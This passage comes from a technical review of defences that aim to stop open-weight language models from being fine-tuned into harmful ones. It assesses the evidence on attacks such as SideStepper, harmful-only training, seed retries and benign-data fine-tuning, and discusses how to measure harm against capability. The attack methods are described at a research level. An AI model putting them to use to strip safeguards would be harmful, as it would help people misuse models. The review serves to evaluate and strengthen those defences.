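Still, this is one defence on one model, and the gap is modest. A lower loss on given harmful answers may not mean that the model writes more harmful answers of its own. The gap could also have a simpler explanation than escape from a plateau. Qi and colleagues found that training on Alpaca weakens refusals even in undefended models, so the benign examples might lower the harmful loss of an ordinary Qwen3 by just as much. Running both attacks on the undefended model would distinguish between these explanations.

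Anyone making such a comparison also has to decide what to hold fixed. If an attacker adds benign examples to a harmful dataset and keeps the number of passes through the data the same, the run has more steps. If the attacker keeps the number of steps the same, the model trains on fewer harmful examples. The first choice favours the mixed objective and the second counts against it, so a careful tester would report both. The paper's October 2026 revision instead studied harmful-only attacks of increasing length.

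### Defences that the experiments left out

The experiments in *One Step to the Side* do not cover every type of defence, although the abstract describes an attack that "breaks defenses across all defense mechanisms". Zloczower and colleagues sort fifteen defences into four kinds by training objective: those that keep the model's refusals stable under small changes, those that strip information from its activations on harmful text, those that simulate an attack, and those that tie harmful progress directly to a loss of capability. The six defences in the results cover every kind except the removal of information, which is how RepNoise works.

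The results also cover only two of the five mechanisms into which the team divide anchoring defences. One makes internal representations robust, as in Vaccine, and the other weakens or flattens the harmful gradient, as in Booster, VAA and Unlearn-Smooth. The results do not include LoX and AntiDote, which try to block low-rank changes to the weights. They also leave out TAR, although it rehearses a much longer attack than any defence the team tested.

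The results also omit SEAM, which the team had classified too. This is the most important omission because SEAM collapses under strong harmful-only attacks, so testing it could show whether a benign-retention term prevents that collapse. With CTRAP and SDD, the term had no clear collapse to prevent in these experiments.

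## Do the defences fail because of the benign-retention term or because of longer training?

SideStepper added a benign-retention term, but it also used far more harmful data than the attacks it replaced, so either could explain its success. In October 2026, Zloczower and colleagues revised their paper and retitled it *A Few Steps Further*. The revision leaves out SideStepper and presents a new attack that minimises only the harmful loss, using no benign data, and runs longer than most of the tests the defences' developers used. Zloczower and colleagues do not explain why they dropped the benign-retention term.

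Their diagnosis changed too. In May they blamed developers for assuming that attackers optimise only for harm, and called the mixed objective the "minimum bar" for future tests. In October they blamed tests with a fixed training budget. Both explanations can be true. But if a harmful-only attack of moderate length already defeats a defence, an attacker doesn't need the mixed objective to break it, and SideStepper's success is little evidence of what the benign-retention term contributed.

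### A longer attack, with an undefended reference

The team applied six defences separately to each of four models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Zephyr-7B. They attacked each of the 24 defended models at three learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the weights. Each of these 72 runs made three passes through 9,000 harmful BeaverTails examples. The team also attacked the four undefended models in the same way.

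| | May 2026 (SideStepper) | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | Harmful loss plus capability loss | Harmful loss only |
| Harmful examples shown, counting repeats | 30,000 | 27,000 |
| Benign examples shown, counting repeats | 30,000 | None |
| Runs per defended model | Three, with different seeds | Three, with different learning rates and one seed |
| Undefended reference | No | Yes |
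| Judge of harm | HarmBench classifier, yes or no | StrongREJECT, graded from 0 to 1 |
| Points at which the team tested the model | End of the attack | 21 points during the attack |

The October attack is long compared with some of the original tests, such as those of CTRAP and SDD, which used at most 1,000 harmful examples, counting repeats. But it is no longer than SideStepper, and its data is close to SideStepper's with the benign half removed. The difference between the two attacks' results still doesn't isolate the effect of the benign data, because the October team also rebuilt the defences and changed the judge and the learning rates.

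The change of judge affects how to interpret the harm scores. StrongREJECT's judge grades each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and the harm score is the average over 1,000 requests. A rise of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the answers went from harmless to fully harmful, or that every answer became one step more harmful.

The revision fixes several weaknesses of the May experiments. Besides adding the undefended reference, the team tuned four defences, keeping the settings that best combined low harm with high capability. They also retrained Unlearn-Smooth to suppress harmful answers in general, because the earlier version only removed biosecurity knowledge. BeaverTails is now a fair test of it, although the retrained version is the team's own adaptation of the method.

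### What longer training did

All 72 defended models were more harmful at the end of the attack than at release, by 0.372 on average. The count alone is weak evidence, since it includes even tiny rises. Comparison with the undefended models gives stronger evidence. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models ended within 0.013 of the undefended one. The defences may have slowed the attack there, but they made almost no difference to the model's final harmfulness.

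VAA on Zephyr was the exception, with a harm score that never exceeded 0.069. This could be real resistance, but the model may also have scored low partly because it was too weak to write a good answer to anything. Before any attack, its average accuracy on the four capability tests was 0.425, compared with 0.664 for undefended Zephyr. Since guessing would score roughly 0.25, the defence had removed more than half of the model's margin over guessing, and few developers would want to release such a model.

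The October experiments used a single random seed and a single harmful dataset, with the examples in the same order on every pass. One run per setting is weak evidence, especially for VAA on Zephyr, the one defence that held, because VAA's results on Qwen3-8B in May varied enormously between seeds. VAA on Zephyr might also have failed if training had continued.

The team took the intermediate measurements from runs planned at full length. An attacker who meant to stop early would plan the training differently and might get further with the same amount of training, so the results may overstate how long a defence delays an attack. The effect of longer training is also hard to separate from the effect of more data during the first pass, because every step brings new examples. Only the second and third passes add training without adding data.

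According to an estimate cited in *TamperBench*, defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside teams find resistance to only several hundred. *Immunizing Models Against Harmful Long-Horizon Fine-Tuning via Contractive Optimization Dynamics*, which proposes a new defence, also observes that thousands of updates overcome defences built on short simulated attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues seem to have narrowed their claim for TAR, from resistance to as many as 5,000 steps in an early version of their paper to "hundreds of steps" in the published abstract.

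### Small changes that broke TAR and RepNoise

An attack doesn't always need longer training to break a defence. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested the published RepNoise and TAR models in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They mostly stayed within the threat models that the defences' developers had set, and changed details that a developer might consider unimportant.

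One such detail was the order of the training examples, which the original code for attacking RepNoise kept the same in every run. Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, changed nothing else, and ran the attack five times at each of three strengths. The published results fell within the range they found. But at two of the strengths, the most harmful of the five runs produced a model about as harmful as an attacked model with no defence.

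Qi and colleagues did the same with three attacks on TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third brought accuracy on biosecurity questions back to only about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each exceeded 60%, close to the undefended model's accuracy. Tamirisa and colleagues had meant to shuffle the data, but a later step in their code appears to have cancelled the shuffling.

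Zhang (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Zhang attacked TAR both by training all the weights and by training a small number of parameters. Models defended with TAR were more resistant than models without a safeguard, but the same attack succeeded from some random starting points and failed from others. Zhang treats this as a critical risk because an attacker needs only one success.

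An attacker who can retry many times has an advantage over a tester who runs only a few trials. Suppose an attack works in one run out of five. A tester who tries it once has an 80% chance of seeing the defence hold, and one who tries it five times will miss the problem about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An attacker who tries ten times has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once.

The attack's training code also affected the results. The RepNoise team's code computed the attacker's loss on the request and on the filler that pads short examples to a common length, as well as on the harmful answer, so part of the training went into predicting text unrelated to complying. When Qi and colleagues used a widely used training library and restricted the loss to the answer, they found the RepNoise model as vulnerable as the undefended one. They also found that 75.3% of the test items appeared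 in the data used to train the defence and to attack it, which could have made either the defence or the attack look more effective than it was.

In the failed attacks on TAR that were examined, the loss shot up during the first few steps because the gradients were extremely large, and the resulting updates seem to have damaged the model. An attack adjusted to avoid this early instability recovered most of the biosecurity accuracy much more consistently. TAR's developers had changed their objective to prevent similar behaviour in an early version, but some of it apparently survived. A defence that depends on this instability protects only against attackers who don't notice it.

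How the model was tested could change the result without any training. The first public version of TAR scored about 25% on the biosecurity questions, no better than guessing. When Qi and colleagues put the same questions in the model's usual chat format and had people or GPT-4o read its full answers, it scored above 45%. The model still had knowledge that the original test had missed. A second version of TAR fixed this, but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

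Averaging results across attacks hid another failure. The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined averaged results over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations of one method on one dataset. Only two used low-rank adaptation, which largely broke the defence. If 26 attacks left accuracy at 30% and two restored it to 70%, the average would be 33%, and the defence would look sound even though an attacker would use one of the two that worked.

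Kuo and colleagues found that tampering without gradient training also worked. It raised the success rate of harmful BeaverTails requests from 2% to 73% for models defended with SEAM, but only from 5% to 26% for those defended with TAR.

### Benign data can break a defence on its own

Qi and colleagues' attacks without harmful data are their most relevant evidence on the benign-retention term. They fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 benign examples that either gave it a new persona or were chosen from Alpaca, and it largely went back to answering harmful requests. They also fine-tuned TAR on the biology text that its developers had wanted it to keep, and it regained most of its biosecurity accuracy.

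Both results conflict with the claim that these defences remove harmful information, since the benign text could not have taught it.

They also strengthen the weakest part of the case for SideStepper, the claim that benign gradients can move a model out of the region an anchoring defence protects. Here benign gradients did this for two such defences. Training on economics texts had barely weakened TAR, so the kind of benign data probably matters a lot, although that training differed in other ways too.

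But the same results mean that a mixed attack could beat these defences without its benign half doing anything to protect capability.

### What the evidence shows about the retention term

The most direct evidence for the term is still the single comparison on Qwen3-8B defended with Vaccine. Zloczower and colleagues recorded the harmful loss after each of five passes through the data:

| Pass | Harmful-only attack | Mixed objective |
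|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.79 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 1.72 |
| 3 | 1.93 | 1.73 |
| 4 | 1.93 | 1.74 |
| 5 | 1.93 | 1.74 |

Longer training doesn't seem to explain this gap. The mixed attack had a lower harmful loss after one pass than the harmful-only attack had after five, and it took fewer steps even if the benign data doubled the number in each pass. The harmful-only loss had also stopped falling, although updates often get smaller towards the planned end of a run, which would flatten the curve anyway.

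In the October results, harmful-only attacks on Vaccine in Qwen3-8B also left the models more harmful than at release, so a harmful loss that has stalled at 1.93 doesn't guarantee that the model still refuses. The team also measured these losses on a small batch of training data, so the losses may not reflect how the model answers new requests.

No one has yet shown that the benign-retention term keeps a model useful when a self-destruction defence would otherwise make it collapse. In some runs of the October experiments, the model became harmful only as its capability fell. Such cases seem worth testing, because an attacker would have good reason to add the term there.

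On present evidence, an attacker usually doesn't need the benign-retention term to make these defended models more harmful. Enough training on harmful data works without it, and sometimes changing the random seed is enough. The term may still make the attack faster or leave the attacker with a more useful model.

### An experiment that would isolate the term

The missing experiment would run the same attack on the same defended model with and without the term. If B_t is the batch of harmful examples at step t and C_t a batch of benign ones, the two attacks would follow these gradients:

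harmful-only: g_h(B_t)

mixed: g_h(B_t) + λg_c(C_t)

Both attacks train on the same harmful examples, in the same order, for the same number of steps. The mixed attack needs about twice the computation per step, so a tester should also report results at equal computation. Common optimisers rescale each step, so the benign gradient takes up part of each step that would otherwise move the model towards harmful behaviour. This is a disadvantage for the attacker, and the comparison should include it.

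Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on benign data alone can weaken a model's safety training, so a third attack should use only the benign data. If this attack makes the defended model nearly as harmful as the mixed attack does, the benign data is probably breaking the defence directly.

The tester should run all three attacks on the undefended model as well. Let H be the harm score after an attack. The extra harm that the term causes because of the defence is

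(H_mixed − H_harmful-only) for the defended model − (H_mixed − H_harmful-only) for the undefended reference

Suppose the benign-retention term raises the defended model's harmfulness score from 0.40 to 0.60 and the undefended model's from 0.70 to 0.75. The defended model's increase is larger by 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15. If this difference were zero, the benign data would be loosening refusals equally in both models, and the result would not show a weakness specific to the defence. An undefended model already close to the maximum score can't rise much further, which would exaggerate the difference. Testing at several points during training would help, since the early measurements come before the undefended model levels off.

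For self-destruction defences, the main outcome is the model's capability at a comparable level of harm. The tester first has to confirm that the harmful-only attack makes the model collapse. SEAM is the best candidate, and SDD would be worth including if someone can reproduce the collapse its developers reported. If the model collapses without the benign-retention term but stays useful with it, at the same level of harm, the term prevents the collapse, as the theory predicts.

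The number of seeds needed depends on the defence. With n runs of each attack and a standard deviation of s between runs, the standard error of the difference between two attacks is about s√(2/n). In the May experiments, s was below 0.05 for fifteen of the sixteen defended models. For those models, five runs of each attack would give a standard error of at most about 0.03, small enough to detect a difference of 0.1. For VAA on Qwen3-8B, where s was 0.285, detecting a difference of 0.2 at two standard errors would take about 16 runs of each attack. The tester should report the worst case for the defender alongside the average.

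A longer harmful-only run would then show whether more training can replace the benign-retention term. If the run eventually matches the mixed attack on both harm and capability, the term only saves the attacker time. If it levels off with less harm or lower capability across seeds and learning rates, the term improves the attack in a way that longer training does not.

The experiment looks feasible. In the work they reported in May, Zloczower and colleagues needed about 1.1 hours on one graphics processor for a typical mixed attack, and about nine hours to generate and score answers to all 18,189 test requests. A sample of 1,000 requests would take about half an hour. Testing the six defences, SEAM and an undefended reference on three models, with three attacks and five seeds, would require 360 runs. With harm and capability tests at four points in each run, this would take roughly 1,500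 processor-hours, excluding the time needed to build the defences, compared with about 2,500 for the experiments reported in May.

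## How should harm gained be measured against capability kept?

Every experiment of this kind measures how harmful the attack made the model and how much capability the model kept. Research teams measure these differently, so the same attack can count as a success under one team's rules and a failure under another's.

### Two kinds of harm score

Some judges answer yes or no. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, trained a classifier c that takes a model's answer x and a description y of the harmful behaviour the request was after. It returns 1 if the answer is an instance of that behaviour and 0 if not. The harm score is the average over N answers:

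(1/N) Σᵢ c(xᵢ, y)

Other judges give grades. StrongREJECT, which Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, introduced, scores each answer as

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 if the model declined and 0 otherwise. The other two terms are ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 harmful requests and gives mediocre answers to the other 60, each rated 3 out of 5 for both specificity and convincingness. A rating of 3 rescales to 0.5, so the StrongREJECT score is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. A yes-or-no classifier would give 0.60 if it counts mediocre answers as harmful and 0 if it doesn't. A model that refuses 70 requests and gives top-rated answers to the other 30 also gets 0.30 from StrongREJECT, although it gives an attacker 30 top-rated answers and the first model gives none.

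A "StrongREJECT" score can come from either of two judges. One is a large general-purpose model given the scoring instructions, and the other is a small model trained to imitate those scores. In *TamperBench*, the undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.85 across malicious attacks with the large judge and 0.76 with the small one, while Qwen3-4B averaged 0.76 and 0.62. Zloczower and colleagues used the small judge in October, so their scores can't be compared with TamperBench's main results, which use the large one.

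HarmBench and StrongREJECT both agree fairly well with human ratings. Souly and colleagues collected human ratings of 1,361 answers on a scale from 0 to 1. Measured against these ratings, the average error was 0.077 for the large StrongREJECT judge, 0.084 for the small one and 0.090 for HarmBench's classifier, compared with 0.580 for a simple search for refusal phrases. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, converted all scores to yes or no and compared them with human labels on 400 answers. StrongREJECT's method matched the human labels 89.5% of the time and HarmBench's classifier 88.3%.

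An attacked model rarely refuses, though, and answers that aren't refusals are harder to judge. Mu's second dataset contained 330 such answers, of which people had labelled 73 as successful attacks. The judge from another benchmark, JailbreakBench, classified 85.5% of them correctly, but only 64.7% of the answers it marked as successful were, and these false positives make an attack look stronger than it is.

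The choice of judge can also reverse a comparison between models. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight judges on the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models under a prompt attack. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. HarmBench's classifier rated Llama-2 more vulnerable (4.4% against 1.9%), OpenAI's moderation tool rated Llama-3 more vulnerable (7.7% against 3.5%), and a human annotator found little difference. HarmBench's classifier missed 14 of Llama-3's misinformation answers, and the moderation tool flagged refusals that mentioned bombs.

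The success rate also depends on the cutoff score. Wan and colleagues found a rate of 4.6% when they counted every answer rated 3 or more out of 5, and 1.3% when they counted only answers with the top rating. Qi and colleagues and the SDD paper both report the share of answers with the top rating, a stricter cutoff that makes a defence look better.

Large differences in harm scores persist across judges. Every judge in the study by Wan and colleagues rated an edit that removes refusals at least 58 percentage points above the prompt attack. So a defence that cuts a harm score from 0.70 to 0.05 has almost certainly had some effect, while the ranking of two defences at 0.05 and 0.08 may depend more on the judge than on the defences.

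Self-destruction defences need extra care because they produce strange text. Mazeika and colleagues require a judge to handle three cases before it is used: answers that begin with a refusal and then comply, random harmless paragraphs, and harmful text unrelated to the request. A model defended with SDD gives fluent answers to the wrong question, which is close to the second case. Answer length also has to be the same for every model, because changing it alone moved success rates by up to 30% under older string-matching judges.

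### Why compliance is not competence

A model can be willing to help with a task but do it badly. Souly and colleagues tested 37 jailbreak prompts on a model that never refuses, so any change in score had to come from the quality of its answers. The prompts that were best at overcoming other models' refusals tended to make this model's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions.

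StrongREJECT penalises vague or unconvincing answers, so it captures some of this. But Souly and colleagues deliberately chose requests that moderately capable models can handle and that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less. A high score therefore shows that a model is willing and coherent, but not that it has any expertise that would make a serious attack easier.

In one test, TamperBench picked the attack on Qwen3-8B purely for its StrongREJECT score, a judge's rating of how harmful the model's responses are. Full fine-tuning then made the model look harmful to the judge but cut its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, from 59% to 18%. Guessing would earn about 10%, so the model had lost most of its ability to reason about difficult questions.

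A low harm score is also ambiguous, because a model can score low by refusing requests or by giving poor harmful answers. After malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base averaged 0.76 and the much larger Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 0.84, though they refused about equally often (12% and 10% of requests). The smaller model scored lower because its harmful answers were vaguer and less convincing.

Harm and capability need to be measured separately. Across 48 combinations of model and attack in TamperBench, the correlation between changes in StrongREJECT score and changes in MMLU-Pro accuracy was only −0.39. Most research on attacks doesn't measure capability. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, three evaluated usefulness.

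### Choosing a baseline

"Harm gained" and "capability kept" both imply a comparison with some other model, and there are three obvious candidates.

The usual choice is the defended model before the attack. This isolates what the attack did, but it hides damage that the defence had already done. The TAR model that its developers released scored 18% on MMLU-Pro before anyone attacked it, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. An attack that left it at 17% would have kept 94% of its capability by this measure, and produced a model that few people would want. (Some of the damage is to formatting, since 22% of the TAR model's answers didn't name an option. A grader that read the whole answer raised the score only to 24%.)

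Llama models protected by CTRL and T-Vaccine, two other defences in TamperBench, scored 7% to 9% on the same test, no better than guessing, so they had no measurable capability left to lose. A rule that capability may fall by at most a tenth would allow their scores to drop by less than one percentage point, which is smaller than the sampling error on the 560 questions the team used.

Capability can rise during an attack. In the October experiments, Zloczower and colleagues attacked a Llama-2 model defended with Vaccine. At the highest learning rate, its harm score rose from 0.013 to 0.393 and its average accuracy rose from 0.451 to 0.537. By the usual measure, the attacker kept 119% of the model's capability, but further training probably restored ability that the defence had suppressed, as with Unlearn-Smooth in May.

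Comparing the attacked model with the undefended model before any attack avoids this problem. It shows how far the attacker's model falls short of an ordinary release, which is closer to what the attacker cares about. But it also counts damage done by the defence as if the attack had caused it. A developer could pass any test of this kind by releasing a model so weak that no attacked version could reach the capability threshold. The baseline is only fair if the developer also reports how much the defence degrades the model for honest users.

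The remaining candidate is the undefended model after the same attack. Of the three, only this one shows what the defence achieved, but it misleads when the attack is weak, because neither model becomes harmful and the defence gets credit it hasn't earned. It can also mislead when the attack is strong, because the attack's settings may suit one model better than the other. "The same attack" should therefore mean the same budget and the same amount of searching for good settings, with the best result kept for each model.

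A tester should report harm and capability for both models, before and after the attack. Readers can then use these eight numbers to make whichever comparison fits their question.

### The highest harm score within a capability limit

TamperBench condenses an attack into a single number by treating capability as a constraint. For a model with capability C₀ before the attack, the summary is

max over attacks and settings of H, subject to C ≥ 0.9 C₀

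where H and C are the StrongREJECT score and the MMLU-Pro accuracy after the attack. A model that starts at 59% on MMLU-Pro has to stay above about 53%.

The team applied this to 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of which carried defences. Of the nine attacks, two trained only on harmless text, as a careless user might, and three trained directly on harmful answers. Three more taught the model to comply when a request contained certain wording, and the last perturbed the model's internal representations without changing its weights. For each pair of model and fine-tuning attack, an automated search tried 40 combinations of settings. The attack on representations needed too much compute to search, so it used fixed settings. The team then discarded every run in which the model lost more than a tenth of its MMLU-Pro accuracy and kept the most harmful of the rest.

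The worst attack on each of the 21 models reached a harm score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. TAR was the best defence, with a worst-case score 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88, but this is the TAR model that scored 18% on MMLU-Pro before the attack.

The benchmark also includes its own implementations of seven defences on three models. With Booster, SDD and two others, the average harm score after malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In a repeat of an experiment from the SDD paper, harmful fine-tuning on 50 and 100 examples did lower MMLU-Pro accuracy, so this implementation of the trap seems to work at least some of the time. The benchmark's search nevertheless found runs that made the models harmful while they lost less than a tenth of their accuracy. Most of the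 malicious attacks used only harmful data, so an attacker may be able to avoid a collapse by trying many settings and keeping the best run, without adding a benign-retention term.

The 10% limit is a convention. Raising it to 20% increased the harm scores further, most visibly for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, and removing it meant including ruined models such as the Qwen3-8B that fell to 18%. If a defence's result depends heavily on the limit, the defence is probably causing some damage during the attack, which would not be visible at a single limit. Reporting the result at several limits requires no new runs.

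The reported worst cases could be too low or too high. The team searched only for harm and applied the capability limit afterwards, so a search that aimed for both might have found a worse case. But the highest of 40 noisy scores is also partly luck. If all 40 runs were equally harmful and their errors independent, the highest score would overstate the harm by about two standard errors. Scoring the winning run again on new requests would remove this bias.

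Relying on one capability test is riskier. The team defends MMLU-Pro on the grounds that when it fell by at least 10%, tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions also fell by that much in 79% to 89% of cases. A drop in MMLU-Pro is therefore a good warning of drops elsewhere, but these figures don't show that a model which keeps its MMLU-Pro score also keeps its other abilities, and the limit depends on that. Changes on LAB-Bench, a test of skills used in biology research, did not correlate with changes on the other tests.

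The summary also doesn't show how much effort the attack took. In another experiment, the team tuned Booster on Qwen3-8B against a much weaker attack, with only 2% harmful data. The harm score after that attack was 0.07, compared with 0.56 without the defence. Under the full-strength attack, every version of the defence the team tried scored 0.82 or higher. A worst-case figure leaves out the first result, which would matter to a developer who feared only the weaker attack.

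### The area under safety times capability

A model that holds out for 400 steps of training has resisted better than one that gives way by step 50, even if both end up in the same state. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore measure the model throughout the attack and compute what they call the tamper resistance integral,

∫₀ᵀ S(t) C(t) dt

Here T is the length of the attack and C(t) is the model's average accuracy on three general tests at step t. The safety score S(t) is the share of WMDP's biosecurity questions the model gets wrong, so it doesn't require a judge of harmful answers. The published values lie between 0 and 1, which suggests they are averages over the attack.

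One method is to multiply safety and capability at each moment of an attack, then add up the products. A model might be perfectly safe but useless for the first half of the attack, then perfectly capable but unsafe for the second half. Its average safety and average capability would both be 0.5, and multiplying those averages would give a score of 0.25, even though the model was never safe and useful at once. Multiplying at each moment correctly gives zero throughout.

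Dahlgren and Muhamed tested eleven models with four attacks of 500 steps each, measuring every 100 steps. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special defence, scored highest at 0.358. Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training as a defence scored 0.321, and an undefended Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.316. The gap between the two Llama models is too small to mean much, because changing a single training setting moved the undefended one's score by 0.022. TAR scored lowest, at 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in its text.

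TAR's result combines an average safety of 0.917 with an average capability of 0.144. Dahlgren and Muhamed conclude that TAR gains safety by sacrificing usefulness, but both figures are odd. Guessing would give a safety score of 0.75, while 0.917 means the model answered only about 8% of questions correctly. It is hard to score that low unless the model fails to give valid answers, which is consistent with the formatting trouble that the TamperBench team found. The safety score is therefore weak evidence of what the TAR model knows, and Qi and colleagues had already shown that how questions are asked can hide much of its biosecurity knowledge.

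A deeper problem is that the integral measures the wrong product for judging an attack. It is high when the model stays safe and useful, which is what a developer would like to see. The attacker wants a model that is harmful and useful. Take two invented models, with average values over an attack:

| | Safety | Capability | Safety × capability | (1 − safety) × capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that collapses | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.135 | 0.015 |
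| Model that gives in | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.195 | 0.455 |

The integral ranks the second model as more resistant, although an attacker gets nearly everything they want from it and almost nothing from the first. A self-destruction defence that worked perfectly would score badly on this measure, even though a developer seems to have little reason to care whether an attacker's failed copy can still answer school science questions well.

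Using the product from the last column instead would fix the ranking, but an average over time would still be a poor measure. An attacker needs only one good checkpoint, and a brief success hardly changes the average.

### Curves over the attack, and two published endpoints

Researchers can avoid choosing a formula by plotting harm and capability over the whole attack for both the defended and undefended models, as Zloczower and colleagues did in their October study. Two of their endpoints, both at the highest learning rate, show how much depends on details that a summary leaves out.

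For Zephyr defended with CTRAP, the harm score rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while average accuracy on the four capability tests fell from 0.574 to 0.501. That is a 12.7% drop (0.073 / 0.574), so under a 10% limit the final model fails and the defence counts as having held. The model needed an accuracy of 0.517 to pass and missed it by 0.016. With the team's weighting of the 600 test questions, the standard error of a single score is about 0.02, so the miss is too small to establish that the model falls below the limit.

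Other reasonable calculations give very different results. Guessing scores roughly 0.25 on these tests, so the model's margin over guessing fell from 0.324 to 0.251, a loss of 23%. Undefended Zephyr scored 0.664 before any attack, and the attacked model is 25% below that. The CTRAP model was already 14% below that baseline before it was attacked, so it would already have failed a 10% limit.

VAA on Qwen3 is a clearer case because capability fell by 44%, from 0.455 to 0.255. That exceeds any sensible limit on capability loss, so this endpoint should not count as a success for the attacker.

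But neither endpoint settles whether the attack succeeded, because the attacker can save checkpoints during training and use any of them. The harm score of VAA on Qwen3 peaked at 0.363 before falling to 0.241. If the model still had a capability score of at least 0.410 at some point when it was already quite harmful, the attacker could have saved a harmful model within the 10% limit. Zloczower and colleagues note that this model lost capability as its harm score rose, at every learning rate, so the checkpoint at the peak may also have lost too much capability. An earlier success seems more likely for CTRAP on Zephyr, since the final model only narrowly failed. For example, a checkpoint with a harm score of 0.45 and a capability score of 0.53 would pass.

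A tester can deal with this by plotting, for each budget B, the best result available to an attacker who spends no more than that:

H*(B) = max over t ≤ B of H(t), subject to C(t) ≥ C_min

where C_min is the lowest acceptable capability. This curve combines TamperBench's constraint with TamperTest's attention to time. It can't go down as the budget grows, which is right, because someone with a larger budget can always stop early. The height of the curve at any B shows how much harm that budget buys, and the distance between the defended and undefended curves shows how long the defence delays an attacker. Ideally each point would come from runs planned for that budget.

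Curves require many more evaluations, and it is difficult to rank twenty models from forty lines. Any weakness in the underlying tests also affects the curves. In the October study, the team measured capability with the same questions it had used to choose settings for four of the defences, so those defences may look slightly better than they would on new questions.

### Measuring dangerous ability directly

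Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers assumed that refusals wouldn't survive, rather than testing whether they would, and asked how dangerous the larger model could become (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They considered an attacker who has technical expertise and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't train a comparable model from scratch.

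The researchers first trained away the model's refusals with reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance. This could bring refusals close to zero while keeping the model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, with web browsing and other tools. In this second part of the study, the dangerous ability is the capability being measured, so there is no trade-off to measure, and a single score reflects both whether the model will help and how well it can.

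Scores from before the attack are hard to interpret because they can reflect refusal as well as lack of skill. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the human experts' baseline of about 20%. That rise reflects both a new willingness to answer and new skill. On debugging laboratory protocols, where refusals are rare, the fine-tuned model still fell short of experts.

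Wallace and colleagues compared fine-tuned gpt-oss with a baseline of other models available to an attacker. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, it scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one test and lower on the others. It generally outperformed the other open models, though often only slightly. On outside tests run with the biosecurity group SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points above the open model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. Fine-tuning made little difference in cybersecurity, where the original model never refused the tasks and mostly made general mistakes, such as giving up too early or mismanaging time.

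OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, that level means giving novices meaningful help towards creating known threats. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model already scored close to gpt-oss or matched it. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

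Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with the rival models. That should make the danger added by gpt-oss look larger than it was, which strengthens their conclusion that its release added little risk. But they also warn against relying on this kind of comparison alone. If every developer shows only that its model is slightly more dangerous than the last one, these small increases can add up to a dangerous level.

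Papers on defences could compare the attacked model with the attacker's alternatives. A defence on a weak model protects very little if a stronger undefended model is free to download, even if the defence scores well against the undefended version of the same model. If the concern is help with biological weapons or hacking, testing the attacked model on those skills is much more informative than using MMLU.

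### What a defence paper should report

A paper that claims a model resists malicious fine-tuning should give readers enough to check both halves of the claim:

1. The judge, its exact version, the cutoff and the length of the answers, with refusal rates and answer quality reported separately. Someone should read a sample of the attacked model's answers and check that the judge is right about them.
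2. Harm and capability for the defended model and the undefended reference, before the attack and throughout it. The cost of the defence to honest users belongs in the same table.
3. The highest harm score at any checkpoint that meets a capability limit fixed in advance. The limit should be relative to the undefended model before the attack and allow for guessing, and results at looser limits should appear alongside it.
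4. The attack budget, the number of settings and seeds tried on each model, and the worst result for the defender as well as the average. The winning run needs a second score on questions that played no part in choosing it or in tuning the defence.
5. At least one capability test that resembles the misuse the developer is worried about.
6. For each attack that failed, whether the model kept refusing or stopped working. A claim of self-destruction needs evidence that the undefended model stayed capable under the same attack.

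## Which defences might hold against an attacker who wants a harmful and useful model?

Most of the defences covered so far train the model against short simulated attacks and leave the harmful knowledge in it. Newer proposals train against longer attacks, keep the knowledge out of the model, give the attacker false answers, or block the gradients that harmful training needs. Several did well in their developers' tests, but few of those tests involved an attacker who was also trying to keep the model useful.

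### Rehearsing longer attacks

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduced PATCHER, an anchoring defence that rehearses hundreds of steps of harmful fine-tuning. TAR also rehearses a long attack, but it runs a new one for every update to the model, which is expensive. PATCHER reuses each attack many times:

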